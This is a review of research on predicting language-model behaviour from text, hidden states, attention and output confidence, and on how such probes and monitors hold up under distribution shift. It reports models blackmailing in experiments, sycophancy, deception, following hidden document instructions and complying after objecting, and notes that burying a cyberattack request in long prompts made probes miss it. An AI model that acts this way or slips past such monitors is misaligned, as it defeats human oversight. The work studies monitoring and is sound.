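# Predicting what a language model will do from its text, hidden states and attention patterns, and whether the predictions survive a change of data

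## What is predicted, from which signals, and how predictions are scored

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, and chance partly determines each piece. Their behaviour is therefore uncertain when a user sends a question, but far from random. Researchers build predictors, usually programs much smaller than the model itself, that estimate whether an answer will be right, or whether the model is about to stop reasoning, will adopt an answer the user has suggested, or will call an outside tool such as a search engine. Developers can use these estimates to run resource-intensive tests only on answers that are probably wrong, or to stop the reasoning once the answer has settled. Safety monitors can use the same methods to raise an alarm about harmful behaviour.

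Predictors use the text so far, the model's hidden states, its attention patterns or its output probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether the internal signals add anything to what a careful reader could get from the text. They have repeatedly found that a predictor with excellent scores on data like its training data does much worse on other data.

### Where the signals arise

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, multiple-choice questions followed by lines such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. What do you think?" They wanted to see when the model goes along with the professor.

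Before the model can process the prompt, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward block transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector that was already there, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives in this form:

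h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feed-forward_ℓ

The hidden state, or activation, h_ℓ is the vector of numbers a model computes for one token at layer ℓ. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

Attention patterns are sets of weights that the model computes in its attention blocks. Each token gets a set that adds up to one and determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. At the final question mark of the example, one set might put 0.4 on "B" and 0.2 on "professor" and spread the rest thinly over the question. Every layer computes many of these sets in parallel.

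After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p = softmax(W · LN(h_L))

Here LN rescales the last state h_L, the matrix W converts the result into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the software then draws a token from this distribution. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

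Output confidence is any signal computed from these probabilities. The simplest is the probability of the answer the model gives. Another is the entropy over the possible answers, H = −Σ p ln p, which is low when one answer has most of the probability. If one of four options has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If all four have 0.25, it is 1.39, the maximum for four options. To measure confidence partway through a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), Ivanova and colleagues interrupt the model, append "So, the answer is:" and record the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

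The remaining signal is the text itself. Surface-text features are those computed from the words alone, such as word counts, length or a text embedding (a vector that summarises a passage's meaning). Anyone with the transcript can compute them, whereas hidden states and attention patterns require access to the running model.

Many predictors take their input at the last token. As *Language-Switching Triggers* points out, this is the only position with access to the whole input, since a token can draw only on what precedes it. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, use this position to compare signals fairly. They show a model a program it has written and ask whether the program is correct, requiring a single-token answer, Yes or No. They record the probability of the answer and the hidden state that produces it, both at that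 position and in the same pass through the model.

Given the model's weights, the text fully determines the hidden states, attention patterns and output probabilities. Any advantage hidden states have must therefore come from the model's computation on the text, which may produce information that an outside reader cannot reproduce. This is called privileged information, and whether it exists for a given behaviour is an empirical question.

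### Forecasting an act and recognising one

Researchers have tried to predict many kinds of model behaviour. Campos and colleagues predict whether a program will pass its tests and, separately, whether the model's own verdict on the program is right. The two can differ, because a model that rejects a broken program has judged it correctly. Ivanova and colleagues predict whether reasoning will end within the next 100 tokens, and also whether Google's Gemma 3 27B will type a command to delete itself after a user has told it many times that its answer is wrong. The behaviours predicted in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) include refusing, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user whom other people judged to be in the wrong. Other researchers try to predict deception.

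Studies use the same kind of classifier both to forecast what a model will do and to recognise an act it has already written down, so the two tasks are easy to confuse. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts errors in tool calls from the hidden state at the last token of a finished call. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. Their predictor scored above 0.90 for each of two models on each of two benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

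Classifiers trained to recognise a behaviour can be poor at forecasting it. Kortukov and colleagues trained two classifiers of the same form on hidden states from reasoning models. One used the states at the end of every sentence, from the start of the reasoning to the final answer. The other used only states from the final answer, where the behaviour was already present. The first identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 percent of the time. The second was much worse at forecasting every behaviour they tried, and the gap narrowed only as the reasoning approached its end. A high score for spotting deception in finished text is therefore weak evidence that the same classifier could have predicted it beforehand.

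An accurate prediction doesn't show what information the predictor used. A request for tomorrow's weather makes a call to a weather tool likely, whatever happens inside the model. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this for the choice among tools, in which a sentence encoder, a separate program that received only the user's request, identified the right tool about as well as the model's hidden state did.

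The professor's hint doesn't fit neatly into either description. The predictor receives the complete reasoning and the answer, so there is no future act to forecast, but it must predict whether the hint caused the model to answer B. The transcript may not show whether the model would have given that answer without the hint, so the label has to come from other runs.

### Why one run makes a poor label

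Training or testing a predictor requires examples with known outcomes. The method that takes the least compute is to run the model once on each example and record what happens. Ivanova and colleagues show why this is weak, using a model that has to name a random number between 1 and 100. Suppose that after some opening words it has a 70 percent chance of naming a number of 50 or below. There is then a 30 percent chance that a single run will label that opening "above 50", and even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would appear to be wrong.

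A prompt often doesn't determine how a model will behave. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt in six collections of behavioural tests, and between 23 and 88 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, produced mixed outcomes. Even trivial differences in wording mattered. In one case, a response that opened with "Okay, so I need to" had a 70 percent chance of ending in compliance with a questionable request, compared with 40 percent for one that opened with "Alright, so I need to".

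The remedy is resampling, which means holding the text fixed up to some point, having the model write the rest many times, and counting the outcomes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Thought Branches*, arguing that studying a single chain of thought is inadequate because a model defines a distribution over many. Kortukov and colleagues resample after every sentence, with ten continuations each time, and use the share that ends in the behaviour as the label. If the true chance is one half, a share based on ten continuations will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, compared with 7 points for fifty.

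Ivanova and colleagues test whether a model is about to stop reasoning by sampling 50 continuations of each prefix, the text up to a chosen point. They label a prefix "will stop soon" if the reasoning ends between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and "will not" if it runs on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discard all other prefixes. This makes the labels reliable but removes the undecided cases, which are common in ordinary use. Sampling this many continuations also takes a lot of compute. The test set for this task has 58 prefixes, while the training set has 46,160, each labelled from a single run by its distance to the point where the reasoning stopped.

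To measure a hint's effect, researchers compare runs with the hint against runs without it. Macar and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times in each condition and kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. Suppose the hinted answer comes up in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for about 40 of the 60, but there is no way to tell which 40. Ivanova and colleagues still label individual runs, counting a run as hint-following if it gives the hinted answer to a question on which the hint has a large effect. In this example, about a third of those labels would be wrong, so even an ideal predictor would be marked wrong on some runs.

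### Probes and the predictors that compete with them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The most common type, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016, is the linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The vector w holds one weight for each component of h, and w·h is the sum of each component times its weight. The bias b is added to this sum, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

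Training adjusts only w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the true label. The language model's weights and hidden states stay fixed. A probe on hidden states of 4,096 components has 4,097 parameters, far fewer than the billions in a language model but still many compared with the amount of training data. Campos and colleagues, for example, train theirs on 512 examples of each class. With so many parameters and so few examples, a probe can easily fit accidental features of the data, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses a version of training that penalises large weights.

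Someone also has to choose the layer and the token. Esakkiraja and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every combination of nine token positions with layers at regular intervals through the model. Another option is to use all the tokens. The simplest way is to average the linear score over them. An attention probe instead learns how much each token should count. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a formula which, for a single set of weights and without a preliminary processing step, reduces to

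score = Σ_j a_j (v·h_j), with a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

The sum runs over the tokens, and q and v are learned vectors. The probe computes the weights a_j from hidden states and, despite the name "attention probe", does not use the model's own attention patterns. So a good result for an attention probe is evidence about hidden states.

Two main types of predictor use only the text. A TF-IDF classifier has much the same form as a linear probe, but its inputs are word counts instead of a hidden state, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection. A language-model monitor is a second language model that reads the text and judges what the first will do. Ivanova and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the monitor. They give it a description of the task, sometimes with a few solved examples, and it replies with yes or no or with a score from 0 to 100. Such monitors are a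 natural alternative to probes, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares them with attention probes at predicting a model's eventual answer.

### Two ways of keeping score

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a predictor scores prefixes by how likely the model is to stop soon. The three prefixes after which the model soon stopped (the positives) score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two after which it continued (the negatives) score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

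A predictor's AUROC depends on which pairs of programs are compared. Campos and colleagues had each model write up to ten programs per problem and pooled the programs from all problems. A predictor that only detects which problems are hard will do well on this pooled set, because most programs for a hard problem fail. When predictors of program correctness were tested on an unfamiliar programming language, their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81 on the pooled programs, but between 0.58 and 0.64 when only programs for the same problem were compared. The same-problem range is the relevant one for a developer who wants to pick the best of ten candidates.

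AUROC scores a predictor without setting a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one to decide when to raise the alarm. G-mean² scores those decisions. It is the true-positive rate (the share of positive cases the predictor flags) times the true-negative rate (the share of negative cases it doesn't flag). A predictor that gets 90 percent of each right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Flagging half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging any other share at random scores less, such as 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for 80 percent. A predictor that flags every case scores 0 because its true-negative rate is zero.

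That last property mattered on the task of predicting whether reasoning would stop soon, where one of the GPT-5.2 monitors predicted yes for every prefix, although only half were positive. Its F1 score, which leaves out true negatives, would still have been 0.67. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses g-mean² in the same form as its main measure of how well a monitor can work from a chain of thought.

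Hint tasks need a variant of the score because nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) replaces the true-positive rate with a weaker requirement, that the monitor flag at least the share of hinted answers that the hint's measured effect accounts for. It also computes the true-negative rate separately for runs with and without the hint and takes the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so that a monitor can't score well just by leaving the easy runs, those with no hint in the prompt, unflagged. A monitor that flags every run or none still scores 0.

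AUROC can stay the same on new data while g-mean² falls. For example, a linear probe might give totals (w·h + b) of −2 and −1 for two negative cases and 1 and 2 for two positive ones. With the threshold at zero, both measures equal 1. If something about a new topic shifts all the hidden states in the same direction, every total might rise by 3, putting the negatives at 1 and 2 and the positives at 4 and 5. The positives still rank above the negatives, so the AUROC is still 1, but every total is now above the threshold, so the true-negative rate and the g-mean² are both 0. A better value of b would fix this, but finding it requires some labelled examples from the new topic.

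Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, measured a milder case of this. Their predictor scores whether a described situation breaks a regulation, using the direction in hidden-state space from the average violating example to the average compliant one. They fitted it in each of 20 regulatory domains and tested it in all the others. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms in the original domain gave a median of 7 percent in other domains, but 26 to 31 percent at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Ivanova and colleagues choose their thresholds on validation data and keep them fixed, so their g-mean² figures on new data reflect how well the thresholds transfer, unlike their AUROC figures.

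### Kinds of distribution shift

A test is in distribution when its data resemble the training data, and out of distribution when they differ in topic, language, format or source. Out-of-distribution tests vary widely in how much their data differ from the training data.

The topic may change between training and testing, for example from ethical dilemmas to mathematics puzzles. Sadhu and colleagues withheld each of 11 collections of compliance and safety data in turn, trained a predictor on the other ten, and tested it on the withheld one. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the training and test examples came from the same collection. A TF-IDF classifier also averaged 0.728 on the withheld collections.

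A change of benchmark usually alters several things at once. Campos and colleagues move predictors between LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that rely on software libraries. A raw drop in score between the two can mislead because one benchmark may be harder. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe for program correctness trained on LiveCodeBench falls from 0.844 there to 0.656 on BigCodeBench, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reaches only 0.688, so most of the drop reflects a harder benchmark. The probe for the correctness of the model's verdict does fail to transfer. It falls from 0.699 to 0.480, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained on BigCodeBench reaches 0.639.

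In the language shift, the problems stay comparable and only the programming language changes, among Python, C++ and Java. The verdict probe's score falls from 0.761 in the language it was trained on to 0.668 in the others. The probability of the model's answer, which needs no training, stays at 0.64 throughout.

A change in prompt length can hurt predictions just as much. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On other short prompts, a linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 14 percent of these requests and an attention probe missed 10 percent. When the request was inside a very long prompt full of program code, they missed 99 and 88 percent. Averaging explains much of the linear probe's failure, since 100 tokens in a million-token prompt contribute only one ten-thousandth of the mean. After training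 on long prompts, the attention probe missed 1.3 percent, but the training took 22 times the resources. These miss rates are for a fixed threshold, so they don't measure how well the probes still ranked attack requests above other prompts.

A less visible shift occurs when someone other than the model wrote the training text. Macar and colleagues call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if not, for instance because a person or another model wrote it. They inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were on course to blackmail someone. Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, whereas sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself had generated in that context cut the rate of blackmail by up to 100 percent. The experiment tested interventions rather than probes, but it gives reason to doubt that a model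 processes other text as it does its own. A probe trained on scripted dialogues may learn from hidden states that seldom occur when the model writes for itself.

An out-of-distribution test can change either the training data or the test data. In most of their tasks, Ivanova and colleagues keep the training data and change the test data. For predicting the end of reasoning and Gemma's self-deletion, they keep one test set of mathematics and logic puzzles and change the training data from other puzzles to a mixture of chemistry, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and general reasoning. Some predictors did better when trained on the mixture, probably because it was more varied, so an out-of-distribution score can be higher than the in-distribution score.

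Predictors often fail under such shifts because they have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to the behaviour. Suppose someone trains a predictor of "will stop soon" on puzzles that take a model about 2,500 tokens to solve. Prefixes close to the end are mostly longer than the others, so the predictor learns to predict yes whenever the text is longer than 2,000 tokens. It correctly labels 90 percent of the positives and 90 percent of the negatives, for a g-mean² of 0.81. On easy questions, which the model finishes in 600 tokens, it never predicts yes and so scores 0.

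Moving the threshold to 500 tokens might well bring the score back up, since longer prefixes are closer to the end among easy questions too. The AUROC could stay high throughout. Neither measure would detect that the predictor contains no information about the reasoning beyond its length. Detecting this requires a test set in which length is not linked to the label. Ivanova and colleagues sort their test prefixes into buckets 500 tokens wide and put equal numbers of positives and negatives into each. The length rule then flags about the same share of both classes at any cut-off, so its AUROC falls to about 0.5 and its g-mean² cannot get much above 0.25.

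Language-model monitors rely on shortcuts too. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed hints to point to wrong answers, monitors distinguished hint-following from independent reasoning with an AUROC above 0.96, and checking whether the answer was wrong was often enough. In the final version of the task, every hint points to the correct answer.

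## The case for reading the text

Text is the easiest of the four signals to obtain, even for closed models, and a word-count classifier takes almost no computing power. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a probe that predicts well may only be recovering information that could be read directly from the words. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, notes that studies that predict whether an answer will be right often report probe accuracies of 80 to 90 percent but rarely compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the question.

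### Word counts, embeddings and monitors

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives each word t in a document d the weight

tfidf(t, d) = tf(t, d) · ln(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number of those documents that contain t. Suppose the collection is three sentences: "Wait, check the sum", "The answer is 12" and "So the answer is 12". The word "the" occurs in all three, so its weight is ln(3/3) = 0. "Answer" occurs in two and gets ln(3/2), or about 0.41, while "wait" occurs in one and gets ln 3, or about 1.10. Each sentence becomes a list of weights, one for every word in the collection, with zeros for the words it lacks.

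A classifier then learns one coefficient per word. For example, it might learn −1.5 for "wait", 2 for "answer" and 0 for every other word. With no bias term, the first sentence gets a total of −1.65, which gives a 0.16 probability that reasoning is about to end. The second sentence gets a total of 0.81, which gives a probability of 0.69. Researchers can see from the coefficients which words produced the prediction.

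The weights ignore word order. Researchers often add pairs of adjacent words, so that "not bad" counts separately from "bad", but these pairs don't link "not" with "bad" in "not at all bad". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares how well a classifier of this type and a method that uses hidden states distinguish positive passages from negative ones. The word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 and the hidden-state method had 0.97, a gap that the paper attributes to negation and sarcasm. Classifiers based on word counts also need many labelled examples. On toxic language, the TF-IDF classifier reached 0.904 with about 5,000 labels but only 0.836 with 500.

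Text embeddings capture more of a passage's meaning. An encoder is a neural network that converts a whole text into one vector, giving similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. A simple classifier then makes a prediction from that vector. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses the encoder E5-large-v2, which stays fixed while the classifier learns from the same 1,600 queries as the probes it is compared with. An embedding also comes from a network's internal computation, but that network is not the model under study, so anything the embedding contributes to a prediction must come from the words.

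Language-model monitors can follow an argument and apply knowledge of the world. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, used them to detect hallucinations, here meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support. The monitor receives the documents, the question and the answer, and replies with the single token True or False. Its probability for True is the score. The prompt includes either eight solved examples or none. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of nine monitors with 4 to 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC between 0.786 and 0.909 on three benchmarks.

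Volodichev and colleagues also trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states and attention statistics, recorded as it processed another model's answer. For each of four Qwen3 models on each of the three benchmarks, this worked better than prompting the same model for a verdict. The model processing the answer had not written it, so all the information came from the text, and a prompted monitor evidently misses some of what a transcript contains. However, the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, which the prompts did not include.

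### What the question and the answer give away

Kazei tested how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. Using 784 factual questions, he compared a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, with four classifiers based on the question. One uses TF-IDF, and the other three use simple numerical features, with two of them also using the question's topic. The classifier with the most information also uses a category that reflects how hard the annotator expected the question to be, which an ordinary text classifier wouldn't have. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers over all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on deliberately obscure ones. Both differences are within the variation between splits of the data.

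Dates are one reason that questions can be so informative. A model's training data contains little or nothing about events after its cutoff, so a classifier can predict many failures from a mention of 2025 in the question. Qwen3-1.7B answered 47 percent of the older questions correctly and 19.5 percent of the newer ones. Kazei included obscure older questions to weaken this link between date and correctness.

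The probe had a clearer advantage in predicting whether a model that fails to answer correctly will refuse or make something up. It beat the best competitor by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The near-tie on correctness for Qwen doesn't extend to Llama 3.2 3B, for which a correctness probe was 21 to 25 points ahead on two public trivia benchmarks.

A model's response often reveals its behaviour. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a TF-IDF classifier that detects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from the response. The classifier therefore recognises sycophancy after it has occurred and does not predict it. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.97, which was 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 below them for Llama-3.1-8B.

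Word counts can also fail badly. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than an attention probe on the evaluation datasets. The words that separate two classes of synthetic conversation may not separate them in other data.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave language-model monitors the harder task of predicting how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. To get examples, they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to explain it.

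A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" led to the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the pipeline renamed the parameters a and b.

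The pipeline has four steps:

1. The target model writes 30 responses to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30 percent of them. For each behaviour it writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a response shows it.
3. Opus then proposes edits to the prompt, usually 10 to 15 per behaviour. The target model writes 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
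4. A language-model judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and only well-supported investigations remain.

Each investigation provides up to four counterfactual claims, which assert that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they leave out claims in between. The gap makes wrong labels due to chance less likely, because with 30 responses per prompt the difference between two frequencies near one half has a standard error of about 13 points. Renaming the parameters of randomNum changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true. The false claims are plausible because they describe edits that Opus had considered worth testing. Further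 filters removed vague causes, results that didn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's hidden states. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. A natural-language autoencoder describes a hidden state in prose. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, each with a short verbal label. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors and obtained these AUROC figures for the claims about Gemma:

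| Information available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and for the 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions moved the AUROC to between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the transcript-only score. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but this brought no improvement.

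Opus, the predictor, did use what the tools returned. When a user pasted in the output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, Gemma misread one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that idea and mentioned nothing specific to decompilers, so Opus correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

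Descriptions of this kind usually mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues point out several limits. The test allowed only read-only tools, which excluded methods that work by intervention, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the hidden states would come close to running the experiment itself. The best achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. The same kinds of tool did help in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word. Such a quirk is easy to spot because it often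 shows up in the hidden states as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The causes of natural behaviours are mostly in the prompt, where a text reader can see them too.

The result also applies only to tools that turn hidden states into words or labelled features for another model to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues did not train a probe on the true and false claims, and a probe might find a signal that is missing from the descriptions. When they trained language models on such claims, a model learned to predict another model's behaviour as well as the other model learned to predict its own.

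### Asking the model about its answer

A developer without access to hidden states can still ask the model more questions. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) have a model answer a question, then pose about 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and record the probability of "Yes" for each. A linear classifier uses these probabilities and a few direct measures of confidence to predict whether the original answer was right.

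On Natural Questions, a benchmark of open-ended factual questions, the follow-up questions gave an AUROC of 0.948 for LLaMA3-8B, compared with 0.652 for a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the figures were 0.949 and 0.699. The follow-up questions did better than the hidden states in all six open-ended comparisons, but the hidden states did better in nine of the fifteen comparisons on benchmarks with a fixed set of answers. The largest gap on these benchmarks was in classifying hate speech, where the hidden states gave an AUROC of 1.000 for LLaMA3-70B and the follow-up questions gave 0.790.

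The follow-up questions were much less informative for the closed models that the method was designed for. On Natural Questions, the AUROC was about 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers vary in meaning, did slightly better for both.

Sam and colleagues also tested transfer between the two open-ended benchmarks with LLaMA3-70B. The hidden-state classifier fell to chance in both directions, while the follow-up classifier scored 0.896 from SQuAD to Natural Questions and 0.793 from Natural Questions to SQuAD. Much of this robustness may come from one input, the model's stated confidence after seeing its own answer. That confidence alone scored 0.798 on Natural Questions and 0.782 on SQuAD, so the other questions added only 0.011 on SQuAD.

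This method requires no internal access, but it needs new responses from the model as well as existing text. The probabilities of "Yes" count as output confidence under the definitions used here, and they can't be computed from a saved transcript alone. Where a provider doesn't reveal them, repeated sampling can estimate them, which lowered the AUROC by less than two points in a test with GPT-3.5. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences still produced useful features, though generally weaker ones, so the classifier may be using statistical regularities in the model's replies more than any honest self-assessment.

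### The organisation of the reasoning

A chain of thought gives a text predictor much more material than a question does. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) examines how the reasoning is organised, ignoring whether individual steps are correct. The models had to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or B)" is satisfiable because setting B to true makes both clauses true, while "A and not A" is unsatisfiable. A separate program, called a solver, determines the right answer.

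Simple text rules assign each sentence a role, such as planning, checking a clause or backtracking. The resulting sequence of roles provides the features. Cycle rate measures how often the reasoning returns to a recent pattern of roles, and transition entropy measures how varied the next role is. Sourav and Balwani compared wrong and correct reasoning on the same formulas. The table gives the average for wrong reasoning by Llama3-8B minus the average for correct reasoning by each model:

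| Feature | Qwen3-14B correct | Llama3-70B correct | Llama3-8B itself correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | −4,643 | +1,270 | +241 |
| Share of sentences that check clauses | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Share of sentences that backtrack | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Cycle rate | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Transition entropy | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Compared with Qwen's correct reasoning, the wrong reasoning is less than half as long, more repetitive and contains much more checking. When the correct reasoning also comes from the Llama family, the wrong reasoning is longer and contains less checking. It still has more cycling and lower entropy, which Sourav and Balwani treat as the robust signs of failure, but the differences shrink to 0.01 and 0.03. Most of the contrast with Qwen therefore seems to reflect how the two families write. When the same model produces both the correct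 and the wrong reasoning, only two differences appear in all three models tested: the wrong reasoning backtracks more often and has slightly fewer sentences. Wrong reasoning has higher entropy than correct reasoning in OLMo2-13B but lower entropy in Llama3-8B.

Sourav and Balwani also used these features to raise an alarm before a model gave a wrong answer. They set a threshold for each model on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. The alarm flagged 80 percent of Llama3-8B's wrong answers, typically 23 sentences before the end, and 78 percent of OLMo2-13B's. It flagged 36 percent of Llama3-70B's, with the median alarm coming zero sentences before the end. These figures are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, which the paper doesn't report.

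For unsatisfiable formulas, the features are useful for detecting a wrong answer after it is given but barely useful for predicting one. Models often answered that they had found a solution where none exists, and the reasoning in those cases contained more checking of candidate solutions and less searching for contradictions. The features separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.795 and 0.905 when computed over the complete reasoning, with answer-related features left out. The AUROC was between 0.507 and 0.570 when only the sentences before the answer were used.

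### When the dataset gives the label away

A text classifier can also score well because of a flaw in the dataset. HaluBench is a collection of 14,900 answers for testing hallucination detectors. The task is to determine whether a given document supports an answer, which is impossible without the document. Volodichev and colleagues gave a TF-IDF classifier only the answer, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

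Most of the collection comes from an older dataset, HaluEval, in which supported answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences. Word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on that part. A probe could use the same cue, so a high score on the unfiltered benchmark is weak evidence that a detector recognizes hallucinations, whether it uses text or hidden states.

Volodichev and colleagues removed the length cue by keeping equal numbers of supported and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length, which left 1,108 of the benchmark's 10,000 answers. On this filtered set, TF-IDF fell to 0.663. A classifier on the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter reader model scored 0.846, or 0.881 with attention statistics added. But TF-IDF used only the answer, while the reader also processed the document and the question. Qwen3.5-9B, prompted as a monitor with all three texts, scored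 0.859.

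## The case for reading hidden states

A model computes thousands of numbers in every layer to produce one token, so its text records only a small part of its computation. When a model's answer, refusal or tool call is in effect already determined, its hidden states may encode it while the text is still restating the question. A probe can detect that outcome with one weighted sum, whereas a reader has to wait for it to appear or work it out independently. Sometimes the text is misleading until the final response, as when a model objects to a harmful request in its reasoning and then complies.

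The argument also requires that a reader of the same text can't make the same forecast, which many experiments test only weakly.

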